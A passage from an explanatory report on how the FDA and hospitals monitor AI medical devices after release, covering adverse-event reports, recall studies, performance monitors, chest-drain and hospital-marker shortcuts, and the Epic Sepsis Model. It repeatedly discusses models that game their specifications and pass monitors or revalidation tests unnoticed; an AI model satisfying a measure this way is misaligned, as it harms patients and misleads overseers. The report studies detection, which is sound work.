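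The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, from the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations. The section on five-day reports, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*, adds that a company may learn from "any trend analysis" that urgent action is needed. Evidence from many patients therefore counts under the rule, but neither section requires a manufacturer to look for it.

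### From a report to a recall

The FDA stores the reports in MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. The agency receives several hundred thousand reports a year, according to *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, a page on openFDA, its public data service. In March 2026, the FDA announced that a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, would replace MAUDE by the end of May. The changeover may have taken longer, since *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) appeared in mid-July. The new platform makes reports easier to search but doesn't change the reporting duties, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Morgan Lewis.

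The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate how often a device fails, track that rate over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, nobody has verified that the device caused the reported events, and the database does not record how often people use each device.

FDA staff review the reports together with other information, and a worrying pattern can lead to a recall. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) explains that the agency can order a recall, but manufacturers usually start recalls themselves. Manufacturers voluntarily recalled all 3,934 devices counted in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, on fiscal years 2020 to 2024. According to ProPublica, the FDA has forced a device recall only four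 times, most recently in 1992. In a recall, the company may repair the device, update its software or change its label instead of taking it away from users.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of how this system works for AI. It combines the FDA's list of AI devices with the agency's clearance records and MAUDE, and covers 823 devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 and 943 reports from the same period. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports on devices without AI. Injuries accounted for 84 reports and deaths for two.

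Most of the reports concern two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes grown from patients' samples (319 reports) and a glucose meter that works with a phone app (275). Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. That figure is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by product type, in which the four types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%. The reports are still heavily concentrated, and most AI devices have none. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found reports for only 36 of the 691 devices they checked.

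The manufacturers of the two products with the most reports may simply be more diligent about reporting, as Babic and colleagues note, so the counts don't show that those products are the worst. A heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need, and those on AI devices are less complete than the rest.

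| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the paper's counts come to 610 of 943 reports, or 65%. The missing locations matter most for detecting specification gaming, because a model that relies on a shortcut may work at one hospital and fail at another, and nobody can see that pattern in reports that don't name the location.

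The categories are unreliable too. Both deaths were of people who used the glucose meter, and in both cases a relative told the company without blaming the device. One relative later made clear that the death was unrelated, and the other mentioned many health complications. In another case, a patient received a negative result from software that analyses blood flow in the heart, then developed serious chest pain. A scan showed that the result had been wrong. The company filed this as an injury, although its investigation traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

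Poor reporting extends beyond AI devices. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of device manufacturers in general. The study found that the FDA had let some companies submit incomplete, inaccurate and late information, which left at least 12,000 adverse events out of the count.

### Failures that users can see

Reports are most useful when users can see that the device is wrong as they use it. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a February 2026 investigation, gives the example of the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The device had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters counted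 at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after the change, with at least 10 people injured by November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Nobody has established that the AI caused these injuries. Both stroke patients have sued, and the companies deny their claims. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters that the reports are evidence only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the device or its AI to the injuries. The number of operations is unknown, so wider use could explain some of the increase. Even so, a jump from eight reports to at least 100 after a software change is a good reason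 to investigate, and the reports allowed people outside the company to see it.

The surgeons in these cases could check the device by comparing the instrument's actual position with the one on the screen. Users could also check the output in another case from the Reuters investigation, in which prenatal ultrasound software was allegedly labelling fetal structures as the wrong body parts. (The software's owner replied that the report indicated no safety issue.) Wrong results can generate many reports when users can check them. In openFDA's counts for all medical devices, updated in September 2026, incorrect or imprecise readings were the second most common problem, with 156,996 mentions, behind dental and other implants that failed to bond with bone.

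Users see no such contradiction when a model relies on a shortcut. When the pneumonia model described earlier reached a correct diagnosis by recognising a hospital's metal token, its output looked exactly like that of a model that had analysed the lungs, and its wrong diagnoses looked like any other model's occasional mistakes. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, of which only about 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

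### Errors that appear only across many patients

Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. Babic and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from this one case whether the device malfunctioned, because even when a device works correctly, about 20% of patients given that estimate won't have the disease.

They then imagine 100 patients who all receive the same 80% prediction, of whom only 30 have the disease. If the device were well calibrated, about 80 would have it, and chance would rarely move that number below 72 or above 88, so the device is clearly miscalibrated. But even with a well-calibrated device, one in five patients given this prediction would be healthy. If 70 different doctors each see one of the 70 healthy patients, none has good grounds for filing a report.

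Anyone who pooled the results would need very few patients to detect an error this large. If the predicted 80% were correct, the chance that three or fewer of the first ten patients had the disease would be less than one in a thousand. Smaller errors take more patients to detect. If the true rate were 75%, a hospital would have to follow roughly 500 patients for a good chance of noticing. It would also have to match each prediction with a later diagnosis, which Part 803 does not require of anyone.

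A single report also cannot show that a device works less well for some groups of patients. A device can be accurate overall but make many more mistakes for older patients or for one ethnic group, and detecting this requires comparing error rates between groups.

If a label promises accurate probabilities and the device gives bad ones, the device fails to meet its specifications, which fits the legal definition of a malfunction. Such faults are sometimes found. Lin and colleagues list one recall of software whose low sensitivity had delayed diagnosis and treatment, and somebody must have compared its results with the truth for a number of patients. A bigger obstacle than the definition is that the reporting rule starts from an event, which usually involves one patient.

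Pooling is also not enough if the outcome is the wrong one. The care-management software would have passed the 100-patient test on spending.

Some useless products never produce an event. Babic and colleagues imagine decision software that does nothing to help emergency doctors sort patients by urgency. The doctors may stop looking at it. They are unlikely to report a malfunction, since nothing has broken, and the manufacturer may never hear of the problem. The researchers compare this with criminal justice statistics, which count arrests but not offences for which nobody was caught. A hospital could detect the problem by tracking how often staff ignore the software's advice, but the FDA's reporting rule does not cover low rates of use.

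### Recalls without a matching report

Recalls can help check the reports, since a recall shows that a manufacturer found something worth correcting. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. They searched MAUDE and a collection of manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries for problems with each device.

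Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, or 4.8%. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and for a quarter of the recalled devices it was at least 1,092 days, or about three years. These figures do not measure how long each fault took to find, because a later update may have introduced some of the faults. They also leave out any fault that nobody had found by August 2024.

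The researchers found no matching report or notice in either database for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The number of recalls without any earlier report is probably lower, because the researchers matched records by manufacturer and device name and could have missed a report that used another name, for example after one company had bought another. However, a match does not prove that a report led to the recall, since the report could have come afterwards.

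Lin and colleagues matched their 691 devices by FDA clearance number instead of name and got a similar result. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the devices, and 26 of those had no linked report. The two studies are not independent because they cover many of the same devices, but their agreement suggests that name matching does not explain the whole gap. Companies presumably found many of these faults in other ways, such as their own testing or complaints that did not meet the reporting threshold.

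The reports still contain useful information. In the study by Lin and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 39% of the devices with a report but only 4% of those without one. Many of the faults had little to do with specification gaming, such as low battery life, a cracked probe handle and software that could bring up the wrong patient's scan.

Ren and colleagues also estimated hazard ratios for recall, which compare the rate of recall at any given time between devices with and without a particular type of problem. The ratio was 3.33 (95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.71) for usage problems, such as using the software in ways the manufacturer had not expected, and 3.09 (0.90 to 12.87) for reports with too little information to identify the problem. Both intervals just include 1, which would mean no difference, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Manufacturers had also recalled 10 of the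 26 devices with reported problems in their output, the category closest to a wrong prediction.

The researchers suggest that usage problems may arise when hospitals use a device in conditions unlike those in which its developers tested it. A model that had learned a shortcut, such as relying on the quirks of one hospital's scanners, could fail this way at another hospital. The manufacturer could then record the failure as a usage problem and advise the second hospital to follow the instructions, which would leave the shortcut in place.

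Recalls were rarer among devices with a reported clinical performance study, meaning an evaluation in a clinical setting.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

These raw rates overstate the effect of a study, because the groups also differ in other ways. After the researchers adjusted for other features, devices with missing information had a recall hazard 1.39 times that of devices with a study (interval 0.84 to 3.52). Product type made a larger and clearer difference. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software. Standalone software may be safer, since it has no batteries or moving parts to fail, but its faults may also be harder to see. Recall figures alone cannot distinguish between these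 explanations.

### Quarterly updates and other repairs

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA regular updates as well as reports of single events. Every three months, manufacturers would tell the agency whether they had significantly changed a device's training data, and whether the device was now being used under substantially different conditions. The FDA already lets manufacturers report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries (*Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers*), so the timetable would not be new.

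This kind of update is designed to report drift, so a manufacturer that had changed nothing would have nothing to submit, even if its product had relied on a shortcut from the start. Babic and colleagues also concede that "substantial" is vague and that patients can change without the manufacturer knowing. They would encourage companies to report too much rather than too little, and to monitor for changes.

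Two of their other proposals are better suited to specification gaming because they don't depend on a change. One is to report performance separately for different demographic and socioeconomic groups. The other is to compare the device's outputs for pairs of patients who are alike in every medically relevant way. The researchers give the example of software that screens moles for cancer by looking for strong contrast with the surrounding skin, and so more often gives false alarms for pale patients. No single false alarm would reveal this shortcut, but a pair of patients with medically identical moles and different skin tones would, if the software called only one of the moles malignant. The comparison works only if the company thinks to vary the right feature, as with the phrases in the CV screener.

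The researchers also want independent investigators to examine deaths and serious injuries before companies file their reports. This would have corrected the reports of the two glucose-meter deaths. It would also delay reporting, since a proper investigation can easily take longer than the 30 days manufacturers now have. Letting companies file first and correct their reports later would preserve the early warning but allow some false entries.

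Another suggestion is a label like those on food, showing which groups of patients a device was trained and tested on. A doctor in California could see that the developers had tested a product only on middle-aged white men in New York, and treat its results with caution. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a label cannot report drift that happens after it is printed. It also would not reveal that developers had trained a model to predict the wrong thing, unless it stated what the model predicts. If the care-management software had carried a notice that its score was a forecast of spending, some hospitals might have questioned it earlier.

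More reporting would also mean more work for the FDA, which had 1,357 products on its AI list when Reuters investigated. Four updates a year on each product would total 5,428, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of event reports, but someone who understands the statistics would have to read each one. Reuters reported that about 15 of 40 AI scientists in one important FDA unit had been laid off or chosen to leave since early 2025. A government spokesperson replied that the agency was still recruiting such experts and applied the same rigorous standards to AI as to other devices.

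Morgan Lewis warns that the new platform will make it easier for outsiders, including plaintiffs' lawyers, to take unverified reports about companies' products out of context. Published accuracy figures could also be misread, since a hospital with sicker patients may get worse results from the same product. That is a reason to publish the figures with details of the patients and the method, and to have the FDA set the measures. Babic and colleagues want the agency to propose benchmarks in draft guidance and ask industry for comments. If each manufacturer chose its own measure, it could keep reporting the one its product already games.

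Any such measure would depend on later diagnoses, most of which are in hospital records. Part 803 requires hospitals to tell manufacturers about deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but not whether its predictions were right for the much larger number of other patients.

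## Monitoring the accuracy of AI devices in hospitals

The FDA could use some of its binding powers to make particular manufacturers check their devices' predictions against later diagnoses. But most of what it has published on the subject since 2025 is advice or a request for ideas.

### What binds manufacturers and what is only advice

The most detailed advice is in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from that January on managing AI devices throughout their life. It was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on a second-tier list, but the agency had since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Two trade groups for device makers, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers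 Association (MDMA), want a comprehensive revision, according to *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Even a final version of the guidance would not be legally binding. The FDA (2025) explains in the introduction that its guidance generally creates no legally enforceable duties, and that "should" means something is recommended, but not required.

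The draft recommends that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance after release, including how they will collect data, detect changes, look for the causes, deploy fixes and inform users. Whether a manufacturer must have one depends on how its device reached the market. More than 96% of AI devices took the 510(k) route, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). On this route, the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for these devices unless the rules for that type of device include one. For a new type of device with low or moderate risk, the agency may make monitoring a "special control", which later devices of the same type must also meet. For the riskiest devices, it may require a plan as a condition of approval.

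The draft discusses shortcuts in its advice on testing before release. The FDA warns that a model can learn features that are peculiar to a study's data and unrelated to the disease, and that good overall results can hide poor ones in a subgroup. It recommends breaking test results down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital and equipment. Its advice on monitoring, however, is about changes in performance, so a manufacturer could follow it closely and never look for a shortcut that the device had relied on since release.

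Every manufacturer must already submit incident reports, which are collected in MAUDE, report certain corrections and removals, and follow the quality management rules in Part 820 of the federal regulations. Those rules cover complaints, feedback, faulty products and corrective action, but they do not require any particular measure of diagnostic accuracy.

The FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect data under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It can do this when it clears or approves the device or at any time afterwards, according to the FDA's *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522*. These orders apply to medium- and high-risk devices that meet at least one further condition. The eCFR lists three: failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, the device will stay in the body for more than a year, or it supports life outside a medical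 facility. The FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies* adds devices that the agency expects to have significant use in children. Software that looks for collapsed lungs would plausibly meet the first condition, since a missed case can be fatal.

Such an order could require data on the right measure, such as how often the software finds a collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet. But the FDA issues these orders only for devices it selects, so it would first need a reason to select this one. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a proposal from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, notes that the agency has described its authority as limited and its resources as inadequate for a significant expansion.

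A manufacturer that expects to update a device can choose to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and their expected effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one, according to the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). How well the plan guards against specification gaming depends on the validation method. If the method uses test data in which a shortcut works, every update that keeps the shortcut can pass.

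| Measure | Is it binding? | What it offers for measuring accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of incidents, corrections and removals | Yes | Information about single events and repairs |
| Quality management rules | Yes | Complaints and feedback, with no set accuracy measure |
| Section 522 order | Yes, once issued | Data on a question the FDA chooses |
| Monitoring as a special control or condition of approval | Yes, for the devices concerned | Whatever measurements the FDA specifies |
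| Monitoring plan under the 2025 draft | No | Mainly detection of changes |
| Change control plan | Voluntary, but authorised changes must follow it | Validation of planned updates |

### Replies to the 2025 consultation

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued in September, asked companies, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in use. It set no policy, but asked which metrics people use, where they get their data, how they divide the work between experts and automated tools, and what prompts a closer look. It also noted that companies evaluate many devices mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not meant to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It focused mainly on drift, and none of its questions dealt specifically with faults present from the first day.

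In one of more than 100 replies, AdvaMed argued against new monitoring frameworks just for AI and wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality rules, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those rules already require companies to act on problems they learn about, and duplicating them could cost money without making anyone safer. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, took the same position, noting that manufacturers already assess device logs and complaints. But logs and complaints don't normally include the patient's final diagnosis, so a company can review both carefully without learning how many cases its software missed.

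According to MedTech Dive, MDMA suggested that "locked" models, which don't change on their own after release, may carry less risk and may not need monitoring. Locking prevents a model from learning a new shortcut, but the model keeps any shortcut it already has, and the hospital's patients and equipment can still change.

The American Hospital Association wanted standards for vendors that included performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to inform users. It argued that vendors must answer for the tools they sell, and that some hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff to monitor AI. It also asked the FDA to add fields to its incident reports for algorithm stability and for differences between the training data and the patients treated. The American College of Surgeons likewise wanted vendors to do the monitoring.

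Putting the duty to monitor accuracy on vendors makes sense, because one vendor can compare results from many hospitals and only the vendor can change the model. But hospitals hold the diagnoses, so a standard that bound only vendors would leave them with the same problem as providers under the EU Act, who must evaluate performance without a right to the evidence. The two lobbies' positions could be reconciled if vendors paid for the measurements and hospitals agreed to supply the diagnoses.

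Patients' groups raised problems that accuracy figures don't measure. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a nonprofit, listed extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why a care plan had changed. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) opened another consultation, on generative AI devices, which also covers monitoring after release.

### How a performance monitor works

Suppose a group of hospitals uses software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. The software processes 10,000 X-rays a month, and 500 of them show a collapsed lung. It flags 1,000 images, including 420 of the 500. Its sensitivity is therefore 84% and its positive predictive value 42%. The hospitals don't know these totals in advance, so they have to estimate them.

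The first step is to choose which cases to check. Suppose a device flags 1,000 of 10,000 images. Checking only the flagged images would give the positive predictive value but would not show whether the device missed any cases. Rereading all 10,000 would be expensive. A reasonable compromise is to check all the flagged images and a random tenth of the other 9,000.

Next, they need true diagnoses. A second radiologist can read each sampled image, or staff can look for a later CT scan. The radiologist should not see the software's output, because a flag may sway the radiologist when the image is unclear and make the software look more accurate than it is. The FDA draft recommends the same kind of masking in studies done before release.

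The hospitals can then estimate the device's sensitivity. The random sample of 900 unflagged images should contain about eight collapsed lungs. Because the sample is one tenth of the unflagged images, eight misses in it suggest 80 in total, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 420 ÷ (420 + 80), or 84%. Such a small number of misses can vary a good deal by chance. The sample could easily contain as few as three or as many as 13, which would put the estimate anywhere from 93% to 76%.

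The fourth step compares the result with a baseline, usually the accuracy measured before release or in the first months of use. The last step is a rule for when to raise an alarm. If the hospitals could check every X-ray, the monthly estimate would usually be within about three percentage points of 84%. They could then set the alarm at 79%, which chance alone would trigger only once in several decades. With the smaller sample, they would have to set the alarm much lower or combine several months of results.

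After a fall to 81%, the measured figure would usually stay above the 79% threshold. The CUSUM charts mentioned earlier are better at catching such a fall. The software would miss about 15 more patients a month than expected, and the chart would add these up. After six months it would show an excess of about 90, and somebody would then have to find out why.

### Monitors without diagnoses

Many monitors track only a model's inputs, such as image brightness, or its outputs, such as the share of X-rays it flags (10% in the example). They don't use true diagnoses, and they can raise an alarm the same day if a scanner breaks or someone installs the wrong software version.

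Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested three drift detectors on chest X-rays in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. One used features of the images, another used the outputs of a diagnostic model, and the third combined the two. The arrival of COVID-19 changed the data naturally, and the researchers created other changes by altering the mix of patients. They found that a model's measured performance was a poor guide to whether its data had drifted. How well the detectors worked depended heavily on the number of images and on which patient features had changed.

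These results support monitoring inputs as well as accuracy, because a new disease can appear in a hospital before it affects any accuracy figure for the existing ones. They also mean that the presence or absence of a drift alarm is only weak evidence of whether accuracy has dropped.

Later work has tried to make the alarms more informative. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis of AI performance drift*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) developed a method to identify whether the prevalence of a disease has changed, the appearance of the images has changed, or both. The method doesn't need new diagnoses, and they reported promising results on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Knowing the type of change would help an engineer choose a repair. For example, if the only change is that a hospital receives more patients with pneumonia,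 retraining the model on images from a new scanner would be pointless.

### Hospital markers and chest drains

The pneumonia model described earlier, which recognised hospitals instead of disease, comes from a study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained the model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It achieved an AUROC of 0.931 on other X-rays from those two institutions but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network.

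In a separate test, a network correctly identified the hospital source for 22,050 of the 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of the 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Knowing the source helped predict the pneumonia label, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

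An AI device that uses a patient's hospital as a shortcut for its predictions could get a higher AUROC when a monitor pools results from several hospitals. Calculating the AUROC separately within each hospital avoids this, since knowing the hospital does not help to rank two patients from the same one.

Chest drains, which let trapped air out of the chest, are harder to deal with. Nearly every hospital X-rays many patients after inserting one, so using the drain as a shortcut also works at a second hospital. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

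Both studies are several years old, and newer models may depend less on these features. The studies are still useful for judging monitors because the researchers measured what the overall figure did not show.

### A steady 84%

The software in the invented example could have the same fault. Suppose 400 of the 500 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain when the X-ray is taken, and the software flags 380 of them. It flags only 40 of the 100 patients without a drain.

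| | With a drain | Without a drain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Flagged | 380 | 40 | 420 |
| Missed | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 40% | 84% |

Sensitivity is 84% this month and will stay at about 84% as long as the mix of patients doesn't change. This matches the baseline, so there is no alarm. Monitoring the inputs would show the usual patients and scanners, and monitoring the outputs would show the usual 10% of images flagged. But the hospitals bought the software to find patients who need attention quickly, and it misses 60% of untreated patients, or 720 people a year.

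Splitting the results by treatment reveals the problem, even with little data. If the software's true sensitivity were 84%, the chance of it flagging four or fewer of ten untreated patients would be about one in 500. Splitting the results adds little work, because a radiologist who is already checking an image can also note whether it shows a drain.

Someone still has to think of making that split. The FDA draft's list of subgroups does not name earlier treatment, although a careful company might include it under disease variables or "other relevant confounding factors". Studying the missed cases, instead of only counting them, is an easier way to discover the split. In this example, three quarters of the misses have no drain, compared with one fifth of all the collapsed lungs. A radiologist who compared 20 of the missed X-rays would have a good chance of noticing that most show no drain.

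Moving the software to an emergency department would also expose the fault. Suppose only 100 of 500 patients there have a drain. The software would flag about 95 of them and 160 of the other 400, so its sensitivity would fall to 51%. An ordinary performance monitor would raise an alarm, even though the model had not changed and its sensitivity in each group was the same as before.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

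In the examples so far, the software does not affect the true diagnosis, but early-warning scores like the one mentioned earlier do affect the outcomes they predict. Researchers call a model's effect on the data later used to judge it "performativity".

A hypothetical model predicts which patients will get worse within two days. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would get worse without extra treatment. The model flags 100 patients, including 60 of those who would get worse. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 60 cases. The records now show that 30 flagged patients and 40 unflagged patients got worse.

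| | If nobody acts on the flags | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who get worse | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who get worse | 40 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

The model is equally good in both columns and has helped 30 people, but its measured accuracy has fallen. If treatment had prevented every case, the model's positive predictive value would have been zero. A vendor that retrained the model on these records would teach it that the treated patients had been at low risk.

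*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) explains why hospitals cannot reliably monitor a risk model just by leaving out treated patients. The remaining patients are mostly those the model considered low-risk, and the selection changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. A monitor can still give valid results from untreated patients if it examines performance among comparable patients and one of two assumptions holds. Either the recorded information accounts for the relevant differences between treated and untreated patients, or any bias from the doctors' choices stays constant over time. The paper also uses simulations to investigate how excessive trust in a model can delay the detection of a decline in its performance.

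The second assumption helps little in detecting gaming that has been present since release. A constant bias cancels out when a monitor compares this month with last month, but it remains in any estimate of the model's absolute performance.

In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) compare monitoring based on ordinary records with monitoring based on data from a deliberate intervention. A hospital could, for example, withhold the predictions for a small random group of patients and track their outcomes under usual care. This gives a more reliable measure of accuracy but raises an ethical problem, because some of those patients might have benefited from a warning. Withholding predictions is easier to justify while a product is new and nobody knows whether its warnings help. The same difficulty affects hospital alerts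 for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Treatment can also distort the measured accuracy of software that detects collapsed lungs. Suppose 100 patients with a collapsed lung arrive without a chest drain, and the software flags 40 of their first X-rays. Doctors eventually find and treat all 100, and each patient has three more X-rays with a drain in place while the lung is still partly collapsed. The software flags 285 of these 300 images. Its sensitivity is then 81% across all the images (325 of 400) but only 40% across the first X-rays, and the lower figure is the one that matters for finding new cases.

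### Re-running the original test data

Coleman and Pencina's proposal for the Paragon Health Institute avoids the expense of new diagnoses by reusing the manufacturer's original test data, which already has diagnoses attached, in periodic "revalidations" after release. Hospitals would not need to see the software's code, nor would manufacturers need access to patients' records. Devices that proved stable would be tested less often.

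Coleman and Pencina designed this method to address what they call unpredictability, where a device may give different outputs for identical inputs, either at once or after a long interval. They would revalidate devices that adapt their outputs as they analyse new data. The method could work well and cheaply for an adaptive model that has got worse. It could also reveal an unannounced faulty update.

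However, a model that uses a shortcut can still be predictable. A locked model that relies on chest drains will usually give the same answers to the same X-rays, so repeating the test will produce the same score. Coleman and Pencina would leave predictable devices to the existing safety processes because they think extra surveillance would bring little benefit. Both the new tests and their other form of monitoring could therefore miss such a model.

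An adaptive model could even pass the repeated test after changing for the worse. Suppose the test data contain 400 collapsed lungs with drains and 100 without, as in the hospitals. After adapting, the software flags 392 of those with drains instead of 380, and 30 of those without instead of 40. Its overall sensitivity rises from 84% to 84.4%, so it passes, although it now finds a quarter fewer of the untreated patients. If the same data are used often, a manufacturer can also tune its product to the test, knowingly or not.

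The rest of the proposal is more promising. For devices whose unpredictability comes from their programming, hospitals would use their electronic records to collect erroneous outputs and undesirable outcomes. They would share summary figures in a registry, where analysts could compare hospitals using the same product. Participation would be voluntary, and the records would contain only errors that somebody had noticed, but a hospital that took most of its X-rays before treatment might still stand out.

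Coleman and Pencina also allow for further tests with data from hospitals, which could make up for the main weakness of the original data. Hospitals could contribute X-rays taken before any treatment, with diagnoses from radiologists who had not seen the software's output. On 100 such images of collapsed lungs, the software in the example would flag about 40 and fail its first revalidation.

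## The Epic Sepsis Model and doctors' own suspicions

In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released software to warn hospital staff that a patient was about to develop sepsis. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early antibiotics and fluids improve the chances of survival. A warning is most useful if it comes before a doctor suspects sepsis and orders those treatments. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had properly tested whether its warnings came that early.

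### How a doctor's order could raise the score

The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item of information a fixed weight and adds up the results. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed it with data from 405,000 patient encounters. The data came from three health systems and covered 2013 to 2015, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. The software recalculated each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes, and Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

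*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model's inputs included laboratory and medication data. Some of these data, such as a high white blood cell count, reflect the patient's body, while others reflect what a doctor thinks. Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they suspect bacteria in the blood, and they often start antibiotics before they have proof. If such orders raise the score, the software can appear to predict sepsis when it is detecting a doctor's suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the right answer has leaked into the inputs.

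The right answers in Epic's training data also came from doctors. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports two problems described by Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who helped lead the first large independent test. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised would not have counted as cases, yet an early warning could have helped them most.

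### The first independent test

Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in Michigan's health system, which had a licence for the model. According to Healthcare Innovation, he became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how well their tools worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, defining sepsis by clinical criteria rather than billing codes alone. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

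With the alert threshold at 6, the software flagged 6,971 hospitalizations. It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. Doctors had already treated most of the patients it caught, and only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

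Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team but not ordinary doctors and nurses. That does not explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more patients. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is a fair point if staff still take the alerts seriously after dozens of false ones.

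Singh told Malcom that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. He did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

### Scores before and after the first order

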